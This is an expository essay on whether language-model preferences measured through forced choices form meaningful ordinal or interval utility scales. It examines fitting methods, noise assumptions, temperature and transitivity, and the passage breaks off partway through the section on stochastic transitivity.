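# Can Language Model Preferences Be Measured on a Meaningful Scale?

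## What does it take to measure something on a scale?

Large language models are the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Researchers study a model's preferences much as economists study a person's. They show it two outcomes, ask which it would choose, and repeat the question for many pairs. They then fit a number to each outcome so that the outcomes the model picks get higher numbers. Economists call these numbers utilities. Measurement theory is the study of when such numbers carry information about the things they stand for. It began with nineteenth-century work on length, heat and sensation, and since the 1950s it has had a mathematical form that applies to preferences as well as to lengths.

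Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) reported in *Utility Engineering* that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, would trade roughly ten lives in the United States for one in Japan. They inferred this rate from forced choices, in which the model had to pick one of two options, and never asked for it directly. Each prompt contained the question "Which implied state of the world would you prefer?", an option A and an option B, and an instruction to reply with a single letter. Some of the options were quantities, such as a number of lives in a particular country. The researchers fitted utilities to the answers, drew a curve through the utilities for each country, and calculated how many lives in one country had the same utility as a given number in another.

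The ten came from arithmetic on fitted numbers, which gives a result whether or not the result means anything. A football player who wears 10 has twice the number of a player who wears 5, but we learn nothing about either player from that ratio. We can learn about a model from sums and ratios of its utilities only if its choices meet certain conditions.

### From observed relations to numbers

The usual account of that something is the representational theory of measurement. Its standard statement is *Foundations of Measurement*, whose first volume Krantz, Luce, Suppes and Tversky published in 1971. Suppes and Zinnes had already surveyed the programme in *Basic Measurement Theory* (1963), dividing the work into two problems: justifying the assignment of numbers to things at all, and determining how far the assignment is unique.

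Measuring length, for example, starts with relations that anyone can observe without numbers, such as whether one rod sticks out past another when they lie side by side, or whether a third rod spans two laid end to end. We then write down the regularities that these observations must obey, which are called axioms. For instance, "longer than" must be transitive, and the order in which we join two rods must make no difference. Such axioms can be false, and Michell (1997), in *Quantitative science and the definition of measurement in psychology*, describes a direct test of the second: if rod x exactly spans rod y followed by rod z, it must also exactly span z followed by y.

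A representation theorem proves that, if the axioms hold, one can assign numbers to the rods so that a longer rod gets a larger number, rods of equal length get the same number, and two rods laid end to end get the sum of their numbers. In practice, one picks a rod as the unit, lays copies of it end to end beside the rod being measured, and counts them. A uniqueness theorem then shows how much the numbers can vary. For length, only the choice of unit is free, so any two valid assignments differ only by a positive multiplier, as lengths in metres and feet do.

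Rizza (2025), in *Measurement theory in the context of scientific enquiry*, compares the numbers to a code. Someone who knows how a researcher assigned them can recover the observed facts from them. A feature of the numbers that varies between equally good assignments doesn't correspond to any fact.

Temperatures can't be added the way lengths can by laying rods end to end. Pouring a cup of water at 30 degrees into another cup at 30 degrees gives water at 30 degrees. Early physicists instead used the height of a mercury column and treated equal amounts of expansion as equal steps in temperature. The physicist Ernst Mach objected in 1896 that different fluids expand at rates that aren't proportional to one another, so equal steps on one thermometer are unequal steps on another. He concluded that there is no fact about which fluid expands evenly until somebody chooses a standard. After that,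 someone still has to choose the size of a degree and the location of zero, and Anders Celsius and Daniel Fahrenheit could choose differently without either being wrong.

Utility resembles temperature more than length. A choice between two outcomes reveals which ranks higher, and there is no obvious way of laying one outcome's value against another's to make a sum. (Choices between gambles can do more, under further axioms.)

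### Scale types and meaningful claims

A scale's type depends on which changes to its numbers keep the representation intact. These changes, such as converting Celsius to Fahrenheit, are called admissible transformations, and a uniqueness theorem specifies them. The psychologist S. S. Stevens introduced the four familiar types (nominal, ordinal, interval and ratio) in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (1946). Suppes and Zinnes added several more, two of which are in the table.

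| Scale | Admissible transformations | Example | What carries information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | Any one-to-one relabelling | Football shirt numbers | Same or different |
| Ordinal | Any strictly increasing function | Mohs hardness of minerals | Order |
| Interval | x → ax + b, with a > 0 | Celsius, calendar dates | Order, and comparisons of differences |
| Difference | x → x + b | Logarithm of a mass | Order, and the size of differences |
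| Ratio | x → ax, with a > 0 | Length, mass | Order, differences and ratios |
| Absolute | None | Number of people in a room | The number itself |

From here the test of a claim is mechanical. A numerical claim is meaningful if its truth does not change under any admissible transformation of the scale. Take the statement that water at 60°C is twice as hot as water at 30°C, an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science*. In Celsius the ratio is 2. The same two cups read 140 and 86 in Fahrenheit, and the ratio is 1.63. The claim is true on one thermometer and false on another that is just as good, so it describes the thermometer. (Physics later found a temperature scale with a zero that is not arbitrary, the Kelvin scale, on which the ratio is 1.10.)

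Warming water from 30°C to 60°C, by contrast, raises its temperature by twice as much as warming it from 30°C to 45°C. The rises are 30 and 15 degrees in Celsius, and 54 and 27 in Fahrenheit. The ratio must be the same on both scales because subtracting one temperature from another cancels the shift b, and dividing one rise by the other cancels the multiplier a.

Averages can fail in the same way. Suppose the two outcomes in one category have utilities 1 and 5, and the two in another have 2 and 3. The first category has the higher mean, 3 against 2.5. If the scale is only ordinal, any change that preserves the order is admissible, so we can replace 1, 2, 3 and 5 with 1, 4, 4.5 and 5. The means are then 3 and 4.25, and the second category has the higher one. A researcher who compares a model's average utility for two kinds of policy therefore needs an interval scale.

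Numbers alone do not determine the scale type, even when they have three decimal places. Suppes and Zinnes warn against inferring it from them, using the example of a spring balance. Somebody hangs two known weights from the spring, marks where the pointer stops for each, and divides the space between the marks into equal parts. The dial looks the same whether the underlying procedure fixes ratios of mass or only an order, because whoever made the dial chose the even spacing.

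### When choices give a ranking

For preferences, the observed relation is the record of which option a model chooses, or ranks at least as high, in each pair from a set. The notation x ⪰ y means that the model ranks x at least as high as y. If x ⪰ y and y ⪰ x both hold, the model is indifferent between them. Whether these preferences can be measured on a scale depends on two axioms about the relation.

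*Completeness* means that for any x and y in the set (including when they are the same option), x ⪰ y, y ⪰ x, or both.

*Transitivity*: if x ⪰ y and y ⪰ z, then x ⪰ z.

*Sparks of Rationality* (2026), which tests language models for rational choice, lists these as the first two of four axioms from von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory of expected utility. The other two concern mixtures of gambles. For a finite set of options, the first two are enough to produce a utility function, and this can be proved by counting alone.

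Let u(x) be the number of options in the set that x matches or beats, including x itself. If x ⪰ y, then by transitivity x matches or beats everything that y does, so u(x) ≥ u(y). If x ⪰ y is false, then y ⪰ x by completeness, so y matches or beats everything that x does. Since y also matches itself, and x does not match or beat y, u(y) > u(x). Therefore x ⪰ y exactly when u(x) ≥ u(y).

Suppose a model ranks a pet parrot first, a bicycle and a free lunch tied for second, and a parking fine last. Counting how many of the four options each one is at least as good as, including itself, gives utilities of 4, 3, 3 and 1. The numbers 1000, 2, 2 and −7 represent the same ranking equally well. In general, if u is a utility function for a ranking and f is strictly increasing, then f(u(x)) ≥ f(u(y)) exactly when u(x) ≥ u(y), so f applied to u is also a utility function for that ranking. Every utility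 function for the ranking can be obtained from u this way, because they all have the same ties and the same order. The scale is therefore ordinal. Mazeika and colleagues likewise describe the utility function as unique up to monotonic transformations in their introduction to the subject.

Rizza turns a ranking into numbers differently, and the method shows how easily unequal spacing can arise by accident. The first option receives some positive number r. The second receives r + 1/2 if the subject prefers it to the first, and r/2 otherwise. An option that falls between two earlier ones receives their average. If r is 1 and four options come up in the order worst, best, second best, third best, they receive 1, 1.5, 1.25 and 1.125. From worst to best, the numbers are 1, 1.125, 1.25 and 1.5, whereas counting gives 1, 2, 3 and 4. The top gap is twice as wide as each of the others only because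 of the order in which the options came up.

It is harder to say what kind of scale an exchange rate needs than what kind a gap needs. The claim that ten of one thing rank equally with one of another is about order, so direct choices could confirm it on an ordinal scale. But the figure for GPT-4o comes from a curve that also uses the spacing of the fitted utilities.

If transitivity fails, there may be no numbers that represent the preferences. Suppose a model picks a over b, b over c, and c over a. A utility function would need u(a) > u(b), u(b) > u(c) and u(c) > u(a), which together imply the impossible u(a) > u(a). We could still score each option by counting how many options it matches or beats, including itself, but all three would score 2, and that tie contradicts every choice the model made. Indifference can also fail to be transitive. Suppes and Zinnes give the example of a listener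 who hears tone a as just as loud as tone b, and b as just as loud as c, but hears a as definitely louder than c, because two differences too small to hear add up to one that is large enough.

Experimenters have measured different things under the name of completeness, although it looks like the easier axiom. Mazeika and colleagues used a model's average confidence in its choices as a proxy, and found that larger models were more decisive and more consistent across versions of the same question. But indifference is compatible with completeness, both by their definition and by the one above. A model that is indifferent between all options has complete preferences, and its utility function is a constant. Completeness excludes only pairs with no ranking, and forced choice makes such pairs hard to see, because the model has to answer with a letter whether or not it has a preference. *The Innate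 Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) uses an index closer to the axiom, the probability that the model's answer is one of the options on the menu. But a model might also answer off the menu because it was trained to decline certain questions, which need not mean that it lacks a ranking.

### What a language model supplies as data

A language model produces a score for every token in its vocabulary, where a token is a word or part of one. A standard formula turns the scores into probabilities, and software draws the next token at random with those probabilities. The model's choice of x is therefore a random draw, though we have so far treated it as an observation as plain as seeing one rod extend past another. In a forced choice, the relevant tokens are the labels A and B. A researcher can sample many answers and count them, or read the token probabilities directly if the developer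 gives access to them. Both methods give a choice probability, which is how often the model picks one option over the other.

A setting called temperature, which has nothing to do with heat, controls how random the draw is. The software divides every score by the temperature before computing probabilities. With scores s(A) and s(B) and temperature τ, and leaving all other tokens aside, the probability of A is

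1 / (1 + exp(−(s(A) − s(B)) / τ)).

If A's score is higher by 1, the model answers A 73% of the time at temperature 1, 88% at temperature 0.5, and 62% at temperature 2. As the temperature approaches zero, the figure approaches 100%, and the model gives the same letter each time the question is repeated. Temperature changes how strong the preference appears but not which option is favoured, so a choice probability reported without a temperature is a little like a reading of 60 degrees without a C or an F. For models that write out their reasoning before they answer, temperature also affects the reasoning. The probability of the final letter depends on that reasoning, so the overall choice probability can be estimated only from repeated runs.

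A single sampled answer gives much less information than a probability. If a model is indifferent between two options and has no bias toward the first, each label should receive half of the probability. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* points out that this split is visible directly in the scores. A single answer sampled from that model is either A or B, and looks exactly like one from a model with a firm preference. Since models often favour a label or a position, researchers commonly ask each question in both orders and combine the answers.

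Applying the theorem about rankings requires converting choice probabilities into a relation. The simplest rule is that x ⪰ y when the model picks x at least half the time. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) uses a more general rule. It presents pairs from a list of seven moral principles and records how often a model judges a violation of one to be worse than a violation of the other. A single order accounts for the data if, for every pair, the model agrees with that order with at least some threshold probability, which the experimenter sets at one half or higher. Any order that meets this condition has a utility function. Setting the threshold above one half makes the test stricter, and there are several corresponding probabilistic versions of transitivity.

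A model's choices also depend on how it was trained. Developers first train a base model to continue text of all kinds. They then train it further, often on human judgements of good and bad replies, to behave as a helpful assistant. Given a forced-choice question, a base model produces a likely continuation of a document containing that question, such as a survey, a quiz or a piece of fiction. An assistant replies in the character its developer trained. The claim about lives in the United States and Japan concerns GPT-4o as an assistant, and may not hold for its base model or for a later version with different training.

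### Does measurement need axioms?

Not everyone agrees that numbers must meet this requirement to count as measurements. In 1932 the British Association for the Advancement of Science appointed a committee to decide whether human sensation can be measured. Its test case was a loudness scale that Stevens had helped construct. After seven years the committee's 19 members still disagreed, and one of them argued that a law relating sensation to stimulus was meaningless until someone explained what it means to add sensations. Stevens replied that the dispute was about the meaning of the word "measurement". He defined measurement, in the broadest sense, as "the assignment of numerals to objects or events according to rules", which leaves the questions of which rules are used and which kind of scale they produce.

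By that standard, both GPT-4o's utilities and shirt numbers are measurements. But Stevens also required an operation for each kind of scale. An interval scale needs a way to determine whether two intervals are equal, and a ratio scale needs a way to determine whether two ratios are equal. Stevens called it "illegal" to compute means from ordinal data, though he thought the practice was often fruitful enough to tolerate. So even the loosest respectable definition of measurement doesn't justify comparing gaps between utilities when we have observed only an order.

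Michell thinks Stevens's definition did lasting damage. Michell defends the older view that measuring means estimating the ratio of a magnitude to a unit of the same kind. This makes sense only if the attribute has quantitative structure, for which Michell gives five conditions. Any two different magnitudes must differ by a third magnitude, addition must not depend on order or on grouping, there must always be a further magnitude between any two, and the series must have no gaps. Whether loudness, intelligence or preference meets these conditions is an empirical question. The scientific task of quantification is to investigate that question, and the instrumental task, which should come second, is to devise a procedure that yields numbers. Michell found that psychologists had mostly gone straight to the instrumental task. Of 44 textbook definitions of measurement in one university's psychology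 library, 39 followed Stevens's formula and none resembled the definition used in physics.

Michell (2000) sharpened the charge in *Normal Science, Pathological Science and Psychometrics*, calling the field of psychological testing pathological because it accepts an untested hypothesis and hides the fact that it has not tested it. Michell (2008) added in *Is Psychometrics Pathological Science?* that the standard curriculum leaves out measurement theory, so students never learn the concepts they would need to raise the question. Something similar may be true of AI research. Perrier (2025) complains in *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence* that people who evaluate AI systems seldom engage with measurement theory, which makes their results hard to compare.

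Borsboom and Mellenbergh (2004), in *Why Psychometrics is not Pathological*, concede part of this. They agree that classical test theory, which defines a person's true score as the average over imaginary repetitions of a test, is untestable, but argue that modern test models can be tested. These models assume an underlying quantity and state how the probability of each answer depends on it, so researchers can check whether the data fit. The models use probabilities because real answers are noisy. Axioms about exact patterns of response are bound to fail somewhere, and insisting on them would rule out nearly all psychological measurement. Their main example is the Rasch model, in which the probability of a correct answer is a logistic function of the difference between a person's ability and an item's difficulty. Models of the same logistic form are common in work on AI preferences, with two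 outcomes in place of a person and an item. Borsboom and Mellenbergh admit that a good fit supports all the assumptions jointly, and never the assumption of quantity alone, but they regard this as normal in science.

This defence is fair as far as noise goes, since a handful of reversed choices should not invalidate a utility scale. How far it supports the scale depends on what the test of fit can detect. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) fitted utilities to the choices of seven models (DeepSeek-V3.2, Kimi K2.5, GPT-5.4-mini, GLM-5.1, MiMo-V2.5-Pro, Qwen3.5-9B and Qwen3.6-Plus) over religions, animals, countries and policies. The fitted utilities predicted choices not used in the fitting with a mean accuracy of 94.4%, and 88.9% in the worst case. For these models and outcomes, that is good evidence that a single ranking describes most of the choices, but it is no evidence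 about the spacing between utilities. The predicted winner of each pair is the option with the higher utility, so cubing every utility would change the spacing and leave the accuracy at 94.4%.

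## How are a model's choices turned into utility numbers?

Every program that fits utilities to a model's choices returns numbers with definite gaps between them. Those gaps depend partly on the choices and partly on assumptions the researcher makes before fitting. The procedure of Mazeika and colleagues is a good example for separating the effects of the choices from those of the assumptions, because several later studies follow it.

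### From answers to choice probabilities

The researchers started with 500 short descriptions of outcomes. Some address the model directly ("You receive a kayak") and others describe the world ("Global poverty rates decline by 10%"). The outcomes range from receiving $10 to an asteroid devastating the Earth. They presented pairs of these outcomes to 23 models, all from 2024 or earlier. Five were proprietary (GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Grok-2) and 18 were open models, from families such as Llama and Qwen.

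In most experiments, the researchers asked each question ten times in each order at temperature 1, and used the share of answers that favoured x as the probability of choosing x. If a model always answers A, the two orders cancel out and the estimate is 0.5, which they interpret as indifference.

Five hundred outcomes make 124,750 pairs, so asking about all of them would take about 2.5 million answers per model. Instead, the researchers began with a random set of pairs in which every outcome appeared equally often, and fitted provisional utilities. They then asked about new pairs whose two outcomes had similar utilities and few comparisons so far, and fitted the utilities again. For the same number of questions, this gave more accurate utilities than picking pairs at random. With a shorter list, researchers can ask about every pair. *How AI Systems Think About Education* (2026) asked about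 all 10,296 pairs of its 144 scenarios, ten times each.

How a study labels the options and handles unparseable replies affects the probabilities it estimates. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) replaces the labels A and B with letters drawn at random for each pair, and discards replies that it cannot parse. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* keeps such replies and counts each one as half a vote for each option. An estimate of 0.5 can therefore come from indifference, a habit of answering A, or a refusal to answer.

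### Two models of a noisy choice

No fixed ranking reproduces answers that vary from one occasion to the next. A random utility model puts the variation into the utilities themselves: each option's utility is drawn afresh for every choice, and the option with the higher draw wins. Mazeika and colleagues used the Thurstonian version, which takes its name from the psychologist L. L. Thurstone, who proposed it in 1927. Each outcome o has a normally distributed utility with mean μ(o) and variance σ²(o). The draws for x and y are independent, so the difference between them is also normal, with mean μ(x) − μ(y) and variance σ²(x) + σ²(y). Since x wins whenever that difference is positive,

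P(x beats y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) ),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. Suppose a kayak has mean 0.9, a horse has mean 0.3, and each has a variance of 0.5. The difference has mean 0.6 and variance 1, so the kayak should win 73% of the time. A program adjusts all the means and variances until the predicted probabilities are as close as possible to the observed ones. The number that researchers report as an outcome's utility is its mean.

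The Bradley–Terry model gives each option a single score s and no variance of its own:

P(x beats y) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(s(x) − s(y)))).

*Optimal Pairwise Comparison Procedures for Subjective Evaluation* (2025), which concerns judgements of qualities such as loudness and distortion, treats the Bradley–Terry and Thurstone models as members of one family. They differ in the curve that turns the gap between two items' scores into a probability, which is logistic for Bradley–Terry and normal for Thurstone.

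The difference between two Bradley–Terry scores determines the odds that the model picks one option over the other. A gap of 0.69 means the model picks x over y about twice as often as the reverse, because e^0.69 is about 2. Some authors report e^s, where s is an option's score, and call it the option's strength. The ratio of two strengths is only a ratio of choice frequencies, so twice the strength does not mean an option is worth twice as much.

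The Bradley–Terry formula has the same form as the one that turns token scores into probabilities, but a language model's preferences may not fit it. The token formula applies to the letters A and B in a single prompt. Bradley–Terry also assumes that, across all prompts, the gap between the two letters' scores equals the difference between two fixed numbers, one for each outcome. If this holds, odds multiply along a chain, so a model that favours x over y by 3 to 1 and y over z by 2 to 1 will favour x over z by 6 to 1. A model's actual answers may or may not follow this pattern.

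### How well the fits predict new choices

Mazeika and colleagues tested their fitted utilities on held-out pairs. They treated the more probable option in each pair as the winner and measured how often the utilities predicted the same winner. This accuracy rose steadily with the scale of the language model.

The mean accuracy of 94.4% in the replication, *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, covers 28 fits, one for each model in each domain. The researchers held back 5% of the pairs, or 459 to 701 per domain, so a fit with this accuracy would mispredict 26 to 39 of them. Accuracy averaged 98.6% for religions, 93.7% for animals, 93.4% for countries and 92.1% for policies. MiMo-V2.5-Pro's utilities for religions predicted every held-out choice, while DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen3.5-9B tied for the lowest accuracy, both on policies.

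Such figures suggest that a model's choices follow a shared order. In the countries domain, 150 options make 11,175 pairs, yet one utility per option was enough to predict held-out pairs with few errors. If a model had decided each pair by a separate coin toss and kept to the result, utilities fitted to the other pairs could not have predicted the held-out pairs correctly more than half the time on average.

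A fit can have high accuracy, however, and still put many nearby options in the wrong order. Two options drawn at random from a ranking of 150 are about 50 places apart on average, so a fit that puts each option within a few places of its correct position will get most pairs right. A high score for one ranking also doesn't rule out a better description. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* found that several rankings predict a model's preferences better than one.

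### The zero and the unit

Adding 10 to every mean in the Thurstonian formula leaves every predicted probability unchanged, because the formula uses only the difference μ(x) − μ(y). The choices therefore do not fix a zero, and researchers have to choose one. In the replication, they set the average utility within each domain to zero. As a result, saving one Christian life has a utility of −2.57 for DeepSeek-V3.2, and saving 1,000 has a utility of +2.49. The negative value means only that saving one life falls below the average for a list made up of lives saved, and it is not evidence that the model would prefer the person to die.

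Multiplying every mean and every standard deviation by 3 also leaves every prediction unchanged, because the top and bottom of the fraction both triple. We can make the gaps as large as we like by increasing the noise in proportion, so the unit of utility is the size of the assumed noise. The Bradley–Terry formula also fixes this size, although no variance appears in it, because its logistic curve assumes noise with a standard deviation of about 1.8.

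The unit of utility depends on the noise in a model's choices, so each model has its own unit. Saving 60 humans has a utility of +3.23 for DeepSeek-V3.2 and +2.05 for GPT-5.4-mini, but we can't infer that DeepSeek-V3.2 has a stronger preference for saving people. It may answer more consistently, or its utilities for the other animals on the list may be spread differently.

The same difficulty arises when one model changes over time. In *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto*, Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026) trained models on invented documents to change their beliefs, then checked what else the training altered. One of their measures was decisiveness, the average of |2P − 1| over pairs of outcomes, where P is the fitted choice probability. It is 0% for a model that is indifferent between all outcomes and 100% for one that always makes the same choice within each pair. When they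 trained the finished assistant version of Qwen3-14B directly on the documents, its decisiveness fell from 65.3% to 33.4%. For a pair of exactly average decisiveness, assuming a normal curve, the utility gap shrinks from 0.94 to 0.43 units of noise. The training may have brought the outcomes closer together in value, or it may have made the answers more erratic. Either change would shrink a gap measured in units of noise, so the utilities don't show which one occurred. Decisiveness avoids the problem of units because it is calculated from probabilities.

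### The shape of the noise

Even if we accept the noise as a unit, we can't say that one gap is ten times another without knowing how gaps turn into probabilities, and the two models differ on this. The table sets the gap for a choice probability of 0.6 to 1 and gives the other gaps as multiples of it. The values for the normal curve assume that all options are equally noisy.

| Choice probability | Gap under a logistic curve | Gap under a normal curve |
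|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.75 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| 0.9 | 5.4 | 5.1 |
| 0.99 | 11.3 | 9.2 |
| 0.999 | 17.0 | 12.2 |
| 0.9999 | 22.7 | 14.7 |

The logistic figures are natural logarithms of the odds. Odds of 0.6 to 0.4 have a logarithm of 0.405, and odds of 0.999 to 0.001 have a logarithm of 6.907, which is 17 times as large. The normal curve has thinner tails, so a choice becomes nearly certain at a smaller gap. Its gap is 0.253 at a probability of 0.6 and 3.090 at 0.999, a ratio of 12. The choice of curve hardly matters up to a probability of about 0.9, but beyond that it strongly affects comparisons of differences.

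In principle, the choices could show which curve is right. If 13 outcomes are ranked so that each beats the one below it 60% of the time, the top outcome should beat the bottom one with a probability of 0.992 under the logistic curve and 0.999 under the normal curve. But 20 sampled answers, ten in each order, would all favour the top outcome 86% of the time under the logistic curve and 98% under the normal curve, so that many answers about a single pair would almost never show which curve is right. Doing so takes thousands of samples or direct access to token probabilities.

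Averaging choice probabilities over the two orders introduces its own distortion, even if the logistic curve is exactly right. Suppose x has an advantage of 1 over y in token score, and the letter A has an advantage of 3 over B. The model picks x with probability 0.98 when x comes first and 0.12 when it comes second. The average is 0.55, so a Bradley–Terry fit would infer a gap of 0.2 instead of 1. With a true gap of 5 and the same advantage for A, the inferred gap is 2.8. The ranking is still right, but the ratio between the two gaps has grown from 5 to nearly 14. A researcher with token probabilities can avoid this by averaging the log-odds for the two orders. Ten samples per order are too few for that, because the log-odds are infinite when all ten answers agree.

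### Choices that are too consistent

When a model always gives the same answer to a comparison, its choices are the easiest to turn into a ranking but the hardest to turn into differences in utility. Suppose a model picks a over b, b over c and a over c every time. Under either curve, the predicted probability of each choice approaches 1 as the gap between the scores widens. Doubling any correctly ordered scores therefore always improves the fit, so no set of scores is best. Scores of 0, 50 and 100 for c, b and a predict the choices almost perfectly, and so do scores of 0, 90 and 100. The resulting scores depend on when the fitting program stops, or on a rule that keeps them from growing too large.

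Fits to hundreds of outcomes usually avoid this problem because some pairs are close enough that the model doesn't always choose the same outcome. The gap between distant outcomes is then the sum of the gaps between neighbours, and the adaptive procedure of Mazeika and colleagues helps by concentrating its questions on close pairs. But if every outcome above some point always beats every outcome below it, the fit can raise the whole upper group without limit and not contradict any choice.

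Davidson and Marschak (1958), in *Experimental Tests of a Stochastic Decision Theory*, give the example of a person who always takes six cents over five and always takes $5,000 over nothing. If equal choice probabilities meant equal differences in utility, the extra cent would be worth as much as the $5,000. They quote an old rule from the study of sensation, that equally often noticed differences are equal "unless noticed always or never". The same problem is common in forced choices about lives saved. A model can be certain that saving two people is better than saving one, because two is more than one, but that certainty doesn't measure how much better it is. The fitted utilities in the replication almost always rose with the number saved within the same group (the average rank correlation was 0.9998), which suggests that the seven models rarely chose to save fewer people in such comparisons.

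The replication also shows how little graded information a fit may rest on. It elicited choices at temperature 0, so asking again would not normally change the answer. It describes this setting as matching the original protocol, although Mazeika and colleagues used temperature 1 for most experiments. Because each pair is asked in two orders, it scores 1, ½ or 0, apart from the occasional quarter when a reply is unreadable. Such data can't show strengths of preference between ½ and 1. The spacing of the utilities then reflects which pairs tied, where the choices contradicted one another, and the normal curve used in the fit.

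This problem is worse in larger models, which Mazeika and colleagues found to be more decisive. Nutter and colleagues measured a decisiveness of 65.3% for the unmodified Qwen3-14B and 84.8% for the much larger Llama-3.3-70B. At those levels, the favoured option in an average pair wins 83% of the time for Qwen and 92% for Llama. As these figures approach 100%, a growing share of the pairs shows only which outcome ranks higher, not by how much.

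Decisiveness by itself also raises held-out accuracy. If a model's true probability of choosing one option over another is 0.55, that option will lose the count in 20 answers about 25% of the time and tie another 16% of the time, so even a fit with the true probabilities would often appear wrong. More decisive models have fewer such pairs, so part of the rise in accuracy with scale may come from a shortage of these close calls, which researchers need to measure differences.

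Reading token probabilities directly partly solves this problem. At any temperature above zero, the formula gives every token some probability, so a researcher with access to these probabilities can distinguish 0.999 from 0.99999, whereas 20 samples would all show the same choice in either case. But these probabilities are in the tails, where the two curves differ most, and reading them does not solve the six-cent problem.

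### Temperature and the limits of correlation

If a researcher reads choice probabilities from tokens, temperature sets the unit of the utility scale, because dividing the token scores by the temperature divides every utility gap by the same factor. Suppose the Bradley–Terry model holds exactly and, at temperature 1, the language model picks x over y with probability 0.6 and v over w with probability 0.9. At temperature 0.5 the odds are squared, so the probabilities become 0.69 and 0.99. Every fitted gap doubles, even though only a software setting has changed.

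Mazeika and colleagues checked whether temperature affects their utilities. For GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, the fitted means at different temperatures had Pearson correlations above 0.99, and the number of samples per question affected GPT-4o's means more than temperature did. This suggests that the utilities' relative positions are stable, but a Pearson correlation cannot detect a change of unit. The calculation subtracts each list's average and divides by its standard deviation, so if one list is exactly double the other, the correlation is 1.

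It is also insensitive to fairly large changes in spacing. For utilities spread evenly between −1 and 1, replacing each utility u with u + u³/2 makes gaps near either end 2.5 times as wide as gaps in the middle that were originally the same size. The new utilities still have a correlation of 0.995 with the old ones. Changes in temperature can produce a milder distortion of this kind when the fit assumes the wrong curve. In the earlier example, a normal curve makes the second gap 5.1 times the first at temperature 1 and 4.5 times at temperature 0.5. The logistic curve, which is the right one for that example, gives a ratio of 5.4 at both temperatures.

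### When probabilities reveal differences

So far, comparing utility differences has depended on assuming a particular curve. In the 1950s, economists asked whether they could do without this assumption. Davidson and Marschak proposed calling u a utility function if, for any four options x, y, z and w, x is chosen over y at least as often as z is chosen over w exactly when u(x) − u(y) is at least as large as u(z) − u(w). This definition requires larger utility differences to produce higher choice probabilities, but does not specify the curve's shape.

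Gerard Debreu proved in *Stochastic Choice and Cardinal Utility* (1958) when such a function exists. In Davidson and Marschak's version of his result, every choice probability must be strictly between 0 and 1, and three conditions must hold.

The quadruple condition applies to any four options x, y, z and w. If the model chooses x over y at least as often as it chooses z over w, then it must choose x over z at least as often as it chooses y over w. Differences between numbers follow the same rule. If x − y is at least as large as z − w, then x − z is at least as large as y − w.

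The second condition is that if one option beats x with a probability above q, and another beats x with a probability below q, there must be a third that beats x with a probability of exactly q.

Finally, the probability that x beats z must depend continuously on the probability that x beats y and the probability that y beats z.

When these conditions hold, the utilities are unique up to the choice of a zero and a unit, so they form an interval scale. Measuring them doesn't require assuming a logistic or normal curve, because one can build the ladder of equal steps described above and count the steps in each gap.

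Language models give two reasons for doubt. A list of 500 sentences is not a rich supply of options in Debreu's sense, although sums of money or numbers of lives might come close. With few options, the probabilities only narrow the differences down. Suppose that a beats c 80% of the time, a beats b 70%, and b beats c 60%. If we give c the value 0 and a the value 1, then b must lie above 0 and below 0.5, and any number in that range satisfies the definition. (The logistic and normal curves would both put it at about a third.)

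The other doubt is that the Thurstonian model of Mazeika and colleagues does not guarantee the quadruple condition, because it allows each outcome its own variance. Suppose x has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 3, while y and z have means of 1 and 0 and standard deviations of 0.5. Then y beats z 92% of the time, while x beats z only 74% of the time. Because y beats z more often than x does, the quadruple condition requires y to beat x at least half the time, but x beats y 63% of the time. The means are in the right order, but the choice probabilities do not track the gaps between them. A language model whose choices looked like this could fit the Thurstonian model extremely well and still have no utility function in Davidson and Marschak's sense.

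### When probabilities may not reveal even an order

*Time Will Tell* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer, 2021) shows that concluding x has the higher utility because it wins more than half the time also depends on an assumption about noise. Suppose the utility of x is 1 higher than that of y on 60% of occasions and 2 lower on the other 40%. Then x wins 60% of the time, but its average advantage is 0.6 − 0.8 = −0.2, so y has the higher average utility. A language model might behave this way if it usually interpreted a question in a sense that slightly favoured x, but sometimes in a sense that strongly favoured y.

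Symmetric noise rules this out, because the option with the higher average must then win more than half the time. The normal and logistic curves are both symmetric, so a researcher who fits either one is assuming that the problem doesn't occur. A stronger assumption, which economists call Fechnerian after the psychologist Gustav Fechner, is that the noise in the difference has the same shape for every pair. Under that assumption, if z beats x less often than it beats y, then x has a higher utility than y, even if nobody has asked about x and y together. The Bradley–Terry model makes this assumption, and so does a Thurstonian model with equal variances.

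These assumptions can determine a study's outcome. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues cite a 2000 analysis of risky choices by Buschena and Zilberman. Alternatives to expected utility theory outperformed it when Buschena and Zilberman assumed the same amount of noise in every choice, but not when they let the amount vary on the same data.

For people, response times can replace the missing assumption, because people decide faster when the difference in utility is large. If y won rarely but by wide margins, as in the example above, people would choose y quickly. So if x wins more often and the choices of y are not much quicker than the choices of x, we can conclude that x has the higher utility without assuming anything about the shape of the noise. This doesn't work for a language model that answers with a single letter, because the model goes through the same layers of computation whether the choice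 is easy or hard.

A researcher can also drop the hidden averages and return to the simple rule that x ranks at least as high as y when the model picks x over y at least half the time. This rule needs no theory of noise. Fitted utilities are always ordered because they are numbers, but the relation this rule produces can contain cycles, and the researcher can only find out whether it does by checking the choices.

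## Are the choices transitive enough to give a ranking?

The at-least-half-the-time rule always gives a complete relation, because one of any two options must win at least half the time. The relation is a ranking only if it is also transitive.

### Transitivity when choices vary

The transitivity axiom is about fixed preferences, so it doesn't directly apply to a chooser who picks x over y 18 times out of 20. If one stray choice counted as a violation, almost no person or model would pass. Researchers therefore replace the axiom with conditions on choice probabilities, and the right condition depends on why the choices vary.

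*Weak stochastic transitivity* requires that if x beats y at least half the time and y beats z at least half the time, then x beats z at least half the time. For a finite set of options, this holds exactly when the relation "beats at least half the time" is a ranking.

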